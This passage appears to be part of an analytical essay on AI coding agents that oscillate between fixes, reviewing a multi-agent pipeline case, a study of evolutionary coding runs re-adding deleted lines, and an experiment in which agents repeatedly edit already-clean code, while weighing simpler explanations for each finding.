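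Conflicting goals can also make an agent alternate between fixes. Dmitry Bondarchuk's *I Let Agents Write My Code* describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third settled disputes. The pipeline sent the coding agent the same feedback four times in a row. A secondary account, codepipelines' *AI Agent Stuck in a Fix-Break-Revert Loop?*, dates the case to March 2026 and says the agent alternated between two incompatible fixes because the specification contradicted itself. On that account, the control loop had two setpoints it could not reach together, and changing the gain would not help. But a reviewer that kept reading an old version of the code could also send the same feedback four times. Checking which version the reviewer read each time would show whether this happened.

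Larger collections of runs show how common such reversals can be. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied 121 runs of systems in which models propose changes to a program and other software selects which versions to develop further. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the program's ancestry. The median gap between deleting a line and adding it back was five iterations.

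The model might propose old ideas again because it cannot see that an earlier version dropped them. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing it the deletion history, which would also test this explanation. Short, common lines could also return by chance. The share of returning lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, but the pool of deleted lines also grows during a run, so matches should become more common even if the model's behaviour does not change.

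Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, call their result oscillation. They asked the coding agents Codex and Claude Code ten times in a row to improve the structure of code that was already clean. Across 60 codebases and five models, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 smaller programs, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 elements it had added per program, and GPT-5.5 removed 1.5. The agents restored elements deleted earlier much less often, at 0.02 to 1.32 per program.

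These counts are weak evidence of oscillation. The study's formula counts adding a method and later renaming it as a removal. All five models also added far more elements than they deleted, so the main trend was growth. The repeated request is a simpler explanation for the editing than the loop's dynamics, because the agent was told to change something every turn and had no target to reach. Repeating the experiment with a request that explicitly allows the agent to leave the code alone would show how much of the editing comes from the request.
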